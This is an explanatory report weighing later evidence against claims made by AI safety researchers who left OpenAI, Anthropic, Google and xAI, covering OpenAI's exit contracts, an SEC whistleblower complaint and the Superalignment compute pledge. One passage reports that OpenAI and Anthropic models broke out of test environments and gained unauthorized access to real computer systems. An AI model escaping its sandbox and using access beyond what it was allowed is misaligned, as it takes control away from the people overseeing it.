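# How later evidence bore out or undercut departing AI safety researchers' claims

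## Who left, what they claimed, and what counts as later evidence

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, from a present-day chatbot that helps write malware to a future system that people can no longer control. Many safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable models, and a steady stream of them has left since 2023. Most resigned, and a few lost their jobs. Some said as they left that their employer was careless, untruthful or unprepared for what it was building. A departure claim is a checkable statement that someone makes about a lab when leaving it or soon after. Many of these claims can now be compared with contracts, court testimony, company admissions and safety reports that came out later.

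Four companies are involved. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021, when its founders left OpenAI to start it. Google owns the laboratory Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

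### The departures

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. He made no complaint about the company and wrote in a post reported by DW that it "has acted very responsibly."

The OpenAI departures of 2024 followed the brief removal of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit board fired him in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to quit. William Saunders resigned in February 2024. He had worked on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had announced in July 2023 to find ways of controlling future superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April and said afterwards that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership." OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, also of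 the Superalignment team, that month for leaking, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

In mid-May the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike publicly criticized the company as he left. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, praised it, writing that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

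Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think this was controversial. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who had worked with Brundage, resigned the next month, unsettled by changes at the company over the previous year. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, also left that November but announced it only in January 2025, when he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

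The next cluster of departures came in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril." He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. CNN (2026) reported that Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left, with farewells that Tech Brew (2026) described as amicable. But Musk said that a reorganization had "required parting ways with some people," so it is unclear whether they chose to leave. OpenAI had also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company cited discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation Beiermeister called "absolutely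 false."

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, writing in posts that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). He had worked at Anthropic for four months, after working longer at OpenAI. He told Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors.

Many others left OpenAI without publicly criticizing it. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained by August 2024. He attributed this to "people sort of individually giving up," though he could not speak for all their reasons. Those who left quietly made no claim to check against later evidence, but reporters have sometimes treated such exits as warnings. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety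 concerns* reported that both Leike and Sutskever had left after complaining about safety, although Sutskever's farewell contained no complaint. Some people leaving OpenAI had also signed contracts that forbade them to criticize it, so their silence does not show that they were content.

### Leike's posts and OpenAI's first reply

On May 17, 2024, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. The warning that a lab was putting products before safety originated in these posts, and former employees and critics of several labs have made versions of it since.

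He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for "quite some time" and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against deliberate attack, confidentiality, effects on society and alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend). He considered these problems hard and was concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to solving them.

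He then said his own team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months. It had sometimes been "struggling for compute," meaning time on the processors that experiments with large models need, and its research was getting harder and harder to do. He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous and said OpenAI was carrying that responsibility on behalf of everyone. In the sentence that nearly all later accounts quote, he said that OpenAI's safety culture and procedures had in recent years "taken a backseat to shiny products." He said the company was long overdue in getting serious about what AGI would mean. He ended by asking the staff to act with the gravity their work called for and telling them he believed they could change the culture.

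Leike's posts contain few details that can be checked. He named no product that OpenAI had released too early, no test that it had skipped and no manager who had refused a request. He gave no figures and did not mention OpenAI's public promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power.

Altman replied the same day that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it," and promised a longer post, 10News reported. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published it on Saturday. They thanked Leike and defended the company's record, saying it had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before that was popular, and put a great deal of work into releasing GPT-4 safely. They pointed to the Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. They expected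 future systems to act on users' behalf and said that making those systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work." They closed by saying that nobody had a proven playbook for the path to AGI.

In their reply, Altman and Brockman neither conceded nor denied that the team had run short of computing power or that products had come first, so the reply settles nothing on those points. They did make one statement that later events could test. They wrote that they were not sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines." Neowin found the reply long-winded and vague. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of that week's events, said more bluntly, "It doesn't really say anything," which is a little unfair given the statement about release timelines.

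### Six types of claim

Leike's posts contain several kinds of statement, and no single piece of evidence could bear on all of them. Departing researchers' claims fall into six types, and how far anyone can check a claim depends largely on its type.

Claims about the content of a document are the easiest to settle, because anyone who obtains a copy can check whether the words are there. In June 2024, for example, a group of current and former OpenAI employees said that the company had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement clauses, which forbid former employees to criticize the company.

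Leike's remark about compute becomes a claim about a broken promise when read alongside OpenAI's public pledge of resources. Checking that claim means comparing what OpenAI pledged with what the team received. The pledge is easy to find, but outsiders do not have the internal records that show what the team received.

Few of the claims concern a specific event. Platformer reviewed what the OpenAI employees had told *The New York Times* in June 2024 and found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The claim was secondhand, but records or witnesses could settle it because it concerned a named company and product and a step that someone either took or skipped.

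Most of what departing researchers say is about culture and priorities, as in Leike's line about shiny products. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about such claims. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it said it was integrating the members into its other research. Kokotajlo confirmed to Goldman that some of them were doing similar work on other teams, but he still thought people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized." No single document could prove or refute that. The evidence would have to come from many decisions, such as how long the company tests its models and what it does when testing conflicts with a launch date.

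Other claims concern a leader's honesty or motives. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith." Testing such a claim requires knowing what executives said to each other in private, which former employees often do not know either. Kokotajlo told Goldman that it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power," but also said that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

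The last type of claim is the forecast, such as the one in Hitzig's resignation essay, which DT Next republished from *The New York Times*. OpenAI had promised to label its advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first version of the ads to follow those rules but worried that later versions would not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override them. Early compliance therefore cannot count against the forecast. Hitzig also set no date by which OpenAI would stop following the rules, which makes the forecast hard to disprove.

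### Five verdicts

Five terms describe how a claim stands in light of later evidence. The table applies each term to Leike's statement that his team was short of computing power. The right-hand column gives hypothetical examples of evidence that would justify each term.

| Verdict | Meaning | What it would take for the compute claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A document shows it, or the company concerned admits it | OpenAI's allocation records show refused requests, or OpenAI says that it refused them |
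| Corroborated | Witnesses or records support it that do not trace back to the person who made the claim | An engineer who ran the computing clusters recalls the refusals |
| Disputed | The company or another witness contradicts it, and no available record decides the matter | An executive says that the team got what it asked for, and nobody releases the records |
| Undercut | Later evidence makes it less likely, or shows it false | The records show that OpenAI met nearly all the requests |
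| Untested | Nobody with access has checked it, or it concerns a date still to come | No reporter, court or outside reviewer looks into it |

Each claim needs its own verdict, because someone can be right about a contract and wrong about a motive. The evidence also has to concern the period the claim describes. Within days of dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI set up a new safety and security committee, and in August 2024 it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Those steps may have improved matters from then on, but they are not evidence against Leike's claims, which were about the years before.

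Evidence older than a claim cannot count as later evidence for it. This is easy to overlook in the case of Coxon's resignation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Those announcements came before Coxon's September posts, and he cited the recent incidents among his reasons when he explained his fears to Mills. Only evidence that came out after September 8 could test his warning.

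Evidence counts as later if it became public after the researcher made the claim. An internal email from 2023 that a court releases in 2026 is a valid test of a claim from 2024, because the public could not weigh the email when the claim was made.

### Independent sources and circular support

At least three articles covered the Superalignment team's troubles in the week Leike resigned. In *Fortune*, Goldman and Kahn reported his posts. *The Decoder* compared the posts with OpenAI's pledge of computing power and concluded that "apparently, that promise was not kept." *TechCrunch*, citing someone on the team, reported that OpenAI had often denied the team's requests for computing power.

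Of the three apparent confirmations, the first two articles rest on Leike alone. *The Decoder*'s conclusion is a reasonable inference from his words, but it is wrong if he was mistaken. *TechCrunch* added a source who described refused requests, where Leike had spoken only of a struggle. That source was unnamed and could have been Leike himself. If it was a colleague, the article adds a useful second witness, but one who was on Leike's side of the dispute and may have learned of the refusals from him. Testimony from a member of a rival team who competed for the same processors would be stronger evidence than testimony from several more members of Leike's team.

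Circular support is apparent confirmation that only repeats the original claim. Lawsuits are a common source of it. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains allegations, not findings, and a lawyer can quote a departing employee's resignation post in it. If a newspaper then reports on the lawsuit, the employee's claim can look like a legal finding.

Compilations also repeat earlier claims. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files," a long collection of concerns about the company's leadership and safety culture drawn from legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, noted that much of this was already public, and her account of the criticisms includes Leike's line about shiny products, by then a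 year old. A collection like this helps readers find claims, but each claim is only as reliable as its original source.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported about 6.1 million views for Leike's post, roughly a million for Sharma's letter in its first two days, and more than 100 million for Coxon's. He explained how belief can grow with exposure using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade," in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience makes him neither more nor less credible than Sharma.

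Lichtenberg's article also shows how a list of warnings can become padded. He counted Sutskever's resignation among the earlier safety-motivated exits because it came amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. Sutskever may well have had such motives, but he said the opposite when he left, and an inference about why someone left does not corroborate what Leike said.

### What the record leaves out

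Most of the available material concerns OpenAI. Eight of the departures described above were from OpenAI in 2024 alone, compared with two from Anthropic in 2026 and one from Google in 2023, and the two xAI founders made no safety complaint. OpenAI is also the company whose exit contracts leaked and whose board fought in public. As a result, there is later evidence of some kind for or against more of the claims about OpenAI, and some of those claims have held up. This does not show that the other labs behave better, because a lab that few people have left angrily, and whose papers no court has opened, would look clean in this record even if it were not.

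The other distortion is harder to see because claims that nobody investigated leave no record. Suppose departing researchers made twenty checkable claims, reporters and courts pursued six, and five of the six held up. We could infer almost nothing from that about the other fourteen. Reporters tend to pursue stories for which somebody already has a document or a willing witness, so the six were probably stronger than the rest from the start. The bias can also favor the companies, since a true claim that nobody outside can examine is never tested.

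## Leaked contracts: the claim that people leaving OpenAI were silenced

When Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, reporters found that hardly any former employees would talk about the company. Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said publicly that he had given up his equity, probably worth a great deal, so that he could leave without signing an agreement. OpenAI seemed to be making departing staff choose between money they had already earned and the freedom to criticize the company. Journalists obtained the contracts, and Altman conceded the central point a day after the first article appeared, a faster admission than for any other departure claim.

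### How the exit agreement worked

The agreement had force because of how OpenAI paid people. It was a private company worth about $80 billion, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests on a schedule, and staff tend to regard vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. But they cannot sell shares in a private company on a stock exchange, so they have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell. OpenAI could therefore hurt former employees by canceling their equity or by excluding them from tender offers.

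Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents showing how this worked. Departing employees received a letter telling them that if they had vested units, they must sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units." A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's came with nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses that had no end date. Piper (2024), who saw the agreement, reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that signers could not criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it, so they could not explain their silence.

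Each side of a contract normally gives the other something, and a company that wants departing employees to stay silent often offers them severance pay. OpenAI offered them only the equity they had already earned.

The letter allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative said OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that a refusal "could impact your equity." A week is not long to find a lawyer and make a decision that could involve millions of dollars, and most people signed.

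After one departing employee took legal advice instead of signing, OpenAI stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and told him that people who refused to sign would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would still own the equity but have no obvious way to turn it into money. OpenAI cited as its authority the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages its equity. Those documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in a sale and also allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

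Nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but threats against vested equity are not. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called such a threat "egregious and unusual."

Even after his refusal, Kokotajlo was still subject to restrictions in papers he had signed when he joined, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*. It is also unclear whether he lost the money, because OpenAI said later in May that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who had not signed. The two accounts are compatible. Kokotajlo accepted the loss before he could know that OpenAI would withdraw its threat, and if the 60 days ran from his departure in April, they had not expired when it did so.

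### Six days in May

Vox published Piper's report on May 17, 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation. Afterward, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

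On Saturday Altman acknowledged in a post that OpenAI's exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity. He said that it should never have been there and that the company was changing the paperwork. He called the episode one of the few times he had felt truly embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message obtained by Vox that the provision dated from 2019. He said "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

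Vox published its second report on Wednesday, May 22, with the documents and the signatures on them. OpenAI apologized again and said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. It also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless OpenAI had likewise agreed not to criticize them. The company did not say how many people this exception covered. In August a spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said more broadly that the May decision voided the provisions for "all current and former employees," Press Herald (2024) reported in an article from *The Washington Post*. Either OpenAI had dropped the exception by then or Bourgeois left it out.

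The documents and the company's own admission therefore confirm the terms of the exit agreement. The claim was settled quickly partly because it concerned the wording of a contract, and because OpenAI had sent similar paperwork to many people. Any of them could leak a copy, and a reporter could compare copies from different people to rule out a forgery or a single odd case. The documents carried the names of senior executives, which made them hard for the company to disown, and it did not try to do so in its replies to Vox.

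Piper, the reporter, read the incorporation documents because OpenAI had cited them to the former employee who challenged its terms. The most awkward page for the company was at the end, where Altman had signed three times.

### OpenAI's defense that it never canceled anyone's equity

In August 2024 Altman again said that OpenAI had held the right to cancel vested equity but had never used it. Kokotajlo's is the only reported case that might contradict him, and the dates suggest that it does not. The evidence therefore does not show that OpenAI stripped its critics of their equity.

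The defense is still a weak answer to the charge of silencing people, because a threat can silence people without being carried out, and this one worked on most of the people who received it. Vox also asked whether OpenAI had used exclusion from tender offers against former employees, or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work," and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. That reply did not address people who refused to sign, who were the targets of the threat wherever they worked next. When Vox published its second report, OpenAI had not promised to let people sell even if they refused to sign or criticized the company.

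It is harder to establish how much criticism the agreement suppressed. Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities before OpenAI had released anyone from the agreement, so the pressure did not stop everybody. Some of those who kept quiet may have had no complaint or may have been loyal to the company. The contracts prove that OpenAI used people's own equity to obtain their silence, but not what those people would otherwise have said.

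The release from non-disparagement clauses did not end the duty to keep company information confidential. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the employees behind the June 2024 "Right to Warn" letter gave so few specifics. OpenAI still enforces the duty. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that the company had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

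### Who at the top knew

Altman's statement that he had not known about the equity clause is still disputed. The main evidence against it is his signature, as chief executive, on the incorporation documents of April 10, 2023, which contained the clause. Under it, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. Vox asked OpenAI how such clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused but did not answer the question.

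Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but executives do sign long legal papers without reading every clause. He could also have known that the company had this power without knowing that staff were using it to pressure people who left. His phrase "this was happening" could refer to the clause or to the pressure. If he meant only the pressure, his signature does not contradict him. If he meant that he was unaware of any such clause, he must have signed an important document about his employees' pay without taking in what it contained, which is believable but a weak defense.

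The documents are more awkward for Kwon. He and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, signed the separation letter, which stated the threat to vested units in one plain sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the nondisclosure agreement. Kwon's own message also shows that people at OpenAI, though possibly not Altman, had noticed the problem about a month before the public heard of it.

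The next accusation came in April 2025 from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Adler and Campbell, had asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit structure. In a declaration filed with the brief, Markov said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). According to Futurism, Markov's account involved an all-staff meeting about the controversy. OpenAI did not respond directly to his claim about Altman.

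Markov's account calls for some caution because he had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. But he also had a financial reason not to help Musk, since much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he stood to lose heavily if Musk won. As an employee, he could report what Altman had told the staff, but the signed documents remain better evidence of what Altman had known beforehand than Markov's conclusion. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, saying its factual assertions did not help with the legal issues then before the court, and did not rule on whether Markov was right.

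### The complaint to the securities regulator

The leaked contracts also raised the question of whether OpenAI had discouraged its staff from talking to the authorities. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about this to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices the sale of stocks and other investments. The Washington Post (2024) revealed the complaint on July 13, after obtaining their seven-page letter to the agency's chairman.

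The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also said that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC may pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case with penalties above $1 million, so an employee who gives up that right loses a strong incentive to report. The whistleblowers wanted the agency to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell past and current staff that they were free to report violations.

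The complaint rested on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law. A threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement can be enough to break the rule. The complaint was harder to confirm or refute than Kokotajlo's claim because only the SEC or a court can rule that a clause was illegal.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Neither point directly answers the allegation, because an employee can have a right under company policy and still sign a contract that appears to take it away, and removing the terms in May 2024 did not change what people had signed before then.

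Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman on August 1 to ask for the revised agreements and for records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time. His staff had already requested records twice in July, and his spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet supplied them. Bourgeois answered that the company's policy protected reports to any government agency and that OpenAI had updated its documents.

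The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the *Post* could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. No outcome had become public by late 2026, but this does not clear OpenAI. According to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, the SEC under the Trump administration has put less emphasis on enforcing Rule 21F-17, which could be reason enough for a sound complaint to have led to no public outcome.

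The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements in which former staff gave up whistleblower awards, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The OpenAI whistleblowers had alleged a similar waiver. Their legal argument was therefore plausible, but no public ruling has tested the claim that OpenAI's agreements were illegal.

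## Reporting from unnamed insiders: the computing power promised to the safety team

Leike wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." No leaked document shows how much computing power OpenAI gave the team, and most of what has come out since is from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. *Fortune* published the first detailed account four days after Leike's posts, and *The New Yorker* published another, with a figure, in April 2026. Both articles bear on whether OpenAI kept its public promise about computing power.

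### The pledge of July 2023

Leike and Sutskever announced the team on July 5 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

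The words "to date" limit the promise to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought or rented later do not count. But the post gave no yearly schedule, and it did not say whether the 20 percent applied to each of the four years or to the whole period. The South China Morning Post's report left out "to date" and wrote of 20 percent of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years," which a reader could take to include everything the company would acquire by 2027.

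The post was also vague about who would get the compute. Its opening lines tied the 20 percent to the new team. But further down, it said the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment, called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said many teams would contribute. OpenAI could therefore give part of the compute to other teams working on the same problem and still keep its promise. Ordinary safety work on ChatGPT would not qualify, because the post described the new team's research as an addition to that existing work. Leike co-wrote the post, so he shares the blame for its vagueness.

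### The refused requests

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drew on about six people who knew how the team worked. They said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between the quarterly meetings. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

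Repeated refusals would explain why the team was short of computing power and why its research was getting harder, as Leike had described. The team did get some work done, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. It could have existed from the start and then worsened, but the two accounts suggest different causes.

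If the shortage came mainly after November, the most likely cause is Sutskever's loss of influence. He had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win its share of the compute. If the shortage began in July 2023, OpenAI was not providing the compute even while Sutskever was there to ask for it. The disagreement over timing makes the reporting slightly more credible, because people who had agreed on a story in advance would probably have given the same dates.

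### The estimate of one to two percent

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker*, in passages quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its actual resources were between one and two percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips." The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI's denial, as Farrow and Marantz reported it, concerns the hardware and not the percentage.

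They also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If Murati did say this, it supports the source who told Kahn that the trouble began in July 2023, and it would be the closest thing to an admission by a senior executive. But it is a private remark that became public about two years later, after she had left OpenAI and founded her own startup, and a sworn answer from her would be much stronger evidence.

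The remark also doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI thought the promise unrealistic when making it. thezvi headed his discussion of the episode "Superalignment Was Always Fake," which goes further than the evidence does, because executives can mean a promise and later find that they need the chips for something else. Leike told the magazine that the project was "a pretty effective retention tool," which implies that some researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because of it. If so, the shortfall mattered to them whatever the executives had intended. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

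### What each reading of the pledge required

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 percent. According to the source, it could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

The total computing owed differs by up to a factor of four between these versions. If OpenAI's July 2023 capacity could produce 100 units of computing a year, "20 each year" meant OpenAI owed 80 units in total, a fifth of what that capacity could produce in four years. Under "5 a year," it owed 20 units in total, a fifth of what the capacity could produce in one year. The back-loaded version also comes to 20 units, with 3 to 6 spread over the first three years and the remaining 14 to 17 in the fourth.

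The estimate in *The New Yorker* is a share of the company's compute, which presumably grew after July 2023. If, for illustration, the company's compute doubled from 100 to 200 units a year, one to two percent would be 2 to 4 units a year. Applying the doubled total to the team's whole existence favors OpenAI, since the total would have been smaller at the start.

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in the first year | Units owed over four years | How 2 to 4 units a year compares with the first-year amount |
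|---|---|---|---|
| 20 each year | 20 | 80 | 10 to 20 percent of it |
| 5 a year | 5 | 20 | 40 to 80 percent of it |
| Mostly in year four | 1 to 2 | 20 | Meets or exceeds it |

If the promise meant 20 units each year, the reported figures clearly fall short. OpenAI's total capacity would have had to grow tenfold while the team existed for a 2 percent share to equal 20 units, and twentyfold for a 1 percent share. If the promise meant 5 units a year, the shortfall is smaller and depends more on the assumption that capacity doubled. If capacity had grown two and a half times, a 2 percent share would have been exactly enough, though a 1 percent share would still have required fivefold growth. The figures are consistent with the back-loaded reading, because it called for one or two percent at first.

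The original plan also gives the back-loaded reading some support. OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and that it could then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. Under that plan, a small team would need little compute early and a great deal later. But the team was asking for more compute in its first year and not getting it. If OpenAI was following a back-loaded schedule, it seems not to have told the team.

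OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so the back-loaded reading no longer worked as a defense, at least if the promise was to the team. The largest allocation would have been due between July 2026 and July 2027, more than two years after the team ended. At 2 to 4 units a year, the team would have received between 1.7 and 3.3 units in its ten months, at most a sixth of the 20 units that the two less demanding readings required. If OpenAI kept the pledge, other teams must have received the rest.

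The researcher's complaint that the team mostly had the worst of the older chips is harder to judge. If the estimate of one to two percent counted chips, then slower chips mean the team's real share of computing was even lower. But the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company could give the team older hardware, even the worst of it, without breaking the pledge.

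### OpenAI's company-wide version of the promise

In a letter dated July 22, 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage safety research was getting. NDTV reported Kwon's reply that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years. On August 1, Altman wrote in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent to safety efforts "across the entire company," and that it had said so the previous July.

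OpenAI had made a narrower promise in its 2023 post, which committed the compute to aligning superintelligence and expressly distinguished that from the company's other safety work. "Safety efforts" could include filtering ChatGPT's answers or watching for misuse, which OpenAI had to do anyway to run its products. Altman did have a basis for denying that the compute belonged to a single team, since OpenAI had said in the post that it expected many teams to contribute. Neither Kwon nor Altman said how much compute the company had delivered so far.

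Altman also did not specify in his post whether the 20 percent still refers to capacity in July 2023 or to whatever OpenAI has at the time, so it is unclear whether his version commits OpenAI to more or less computing power than the original. Under the first reading, the allocation becomes a smaller share of capacity every year. If total capacity reached 1,000 on the scale used above, 20 units a year would be only 2 percent of it. Under the second reading, the allocation would be 200 units, though spread over a much wider range of work.

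Leike's own claim that his team struggled for compute is corroborated, and so is the claim that the team received far less than a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity. Whether OpenAI broke its pledge is disputed, because the company says it is keeping it and there is no public record of what other teams received. The pledge's four-year period does not end until July 2027.

### How far to trust the unnamed sources

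Kahn had about six sources and Farrow and Marantz had four, but some may be the same people. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, and both articles drew on people who had been on the team or close to it. If all four of Farrow and Marantz's sources had also spoken to Kahn two years earlier, the two articles would have about six sources between them. The unnamed team member whom *TechCrunch* cited in May 2024 could also be one of them.

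Leike, who spoke to *The New Yorker* on the record about other matters, could also be one of the four people who gave the estimate. If he was, three other people still gave it. He is less likely to be the source for much of Kahn's article, which presents its sources as backing up what he said. Some of those sources also said they feared losing their jobs, so they presumably still worked at OpenAI, and Leike had already resigned.

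Kahn's sources had good reason to stay anonymous. Some feared losing their vested equity, and his article appeared on May 21, 2024, before OpenAI had released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. By 2026 that reason had largely gone, but the sources still had a duty of confidentiality, which would likely cover internal information such as how computing power was divided among teams.

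Because the sources are unnamed, readers still cannot tell how each one knew the team's share. To state it as a percentage, a source would need to know both how much compute the team used and how much the whole company had. Members of the team would know the first from their daily work. The second is a commercial secret. A team leader or a manager of the computing clusters might have seen the actual figure, but a junior researcher might only have guessed at it. An error in the total would change the percentage, though probably not enough to support the reading of 20 units each year. Even if the team's true share had been three times the reported one, it would have received 6 to 12 units a year.

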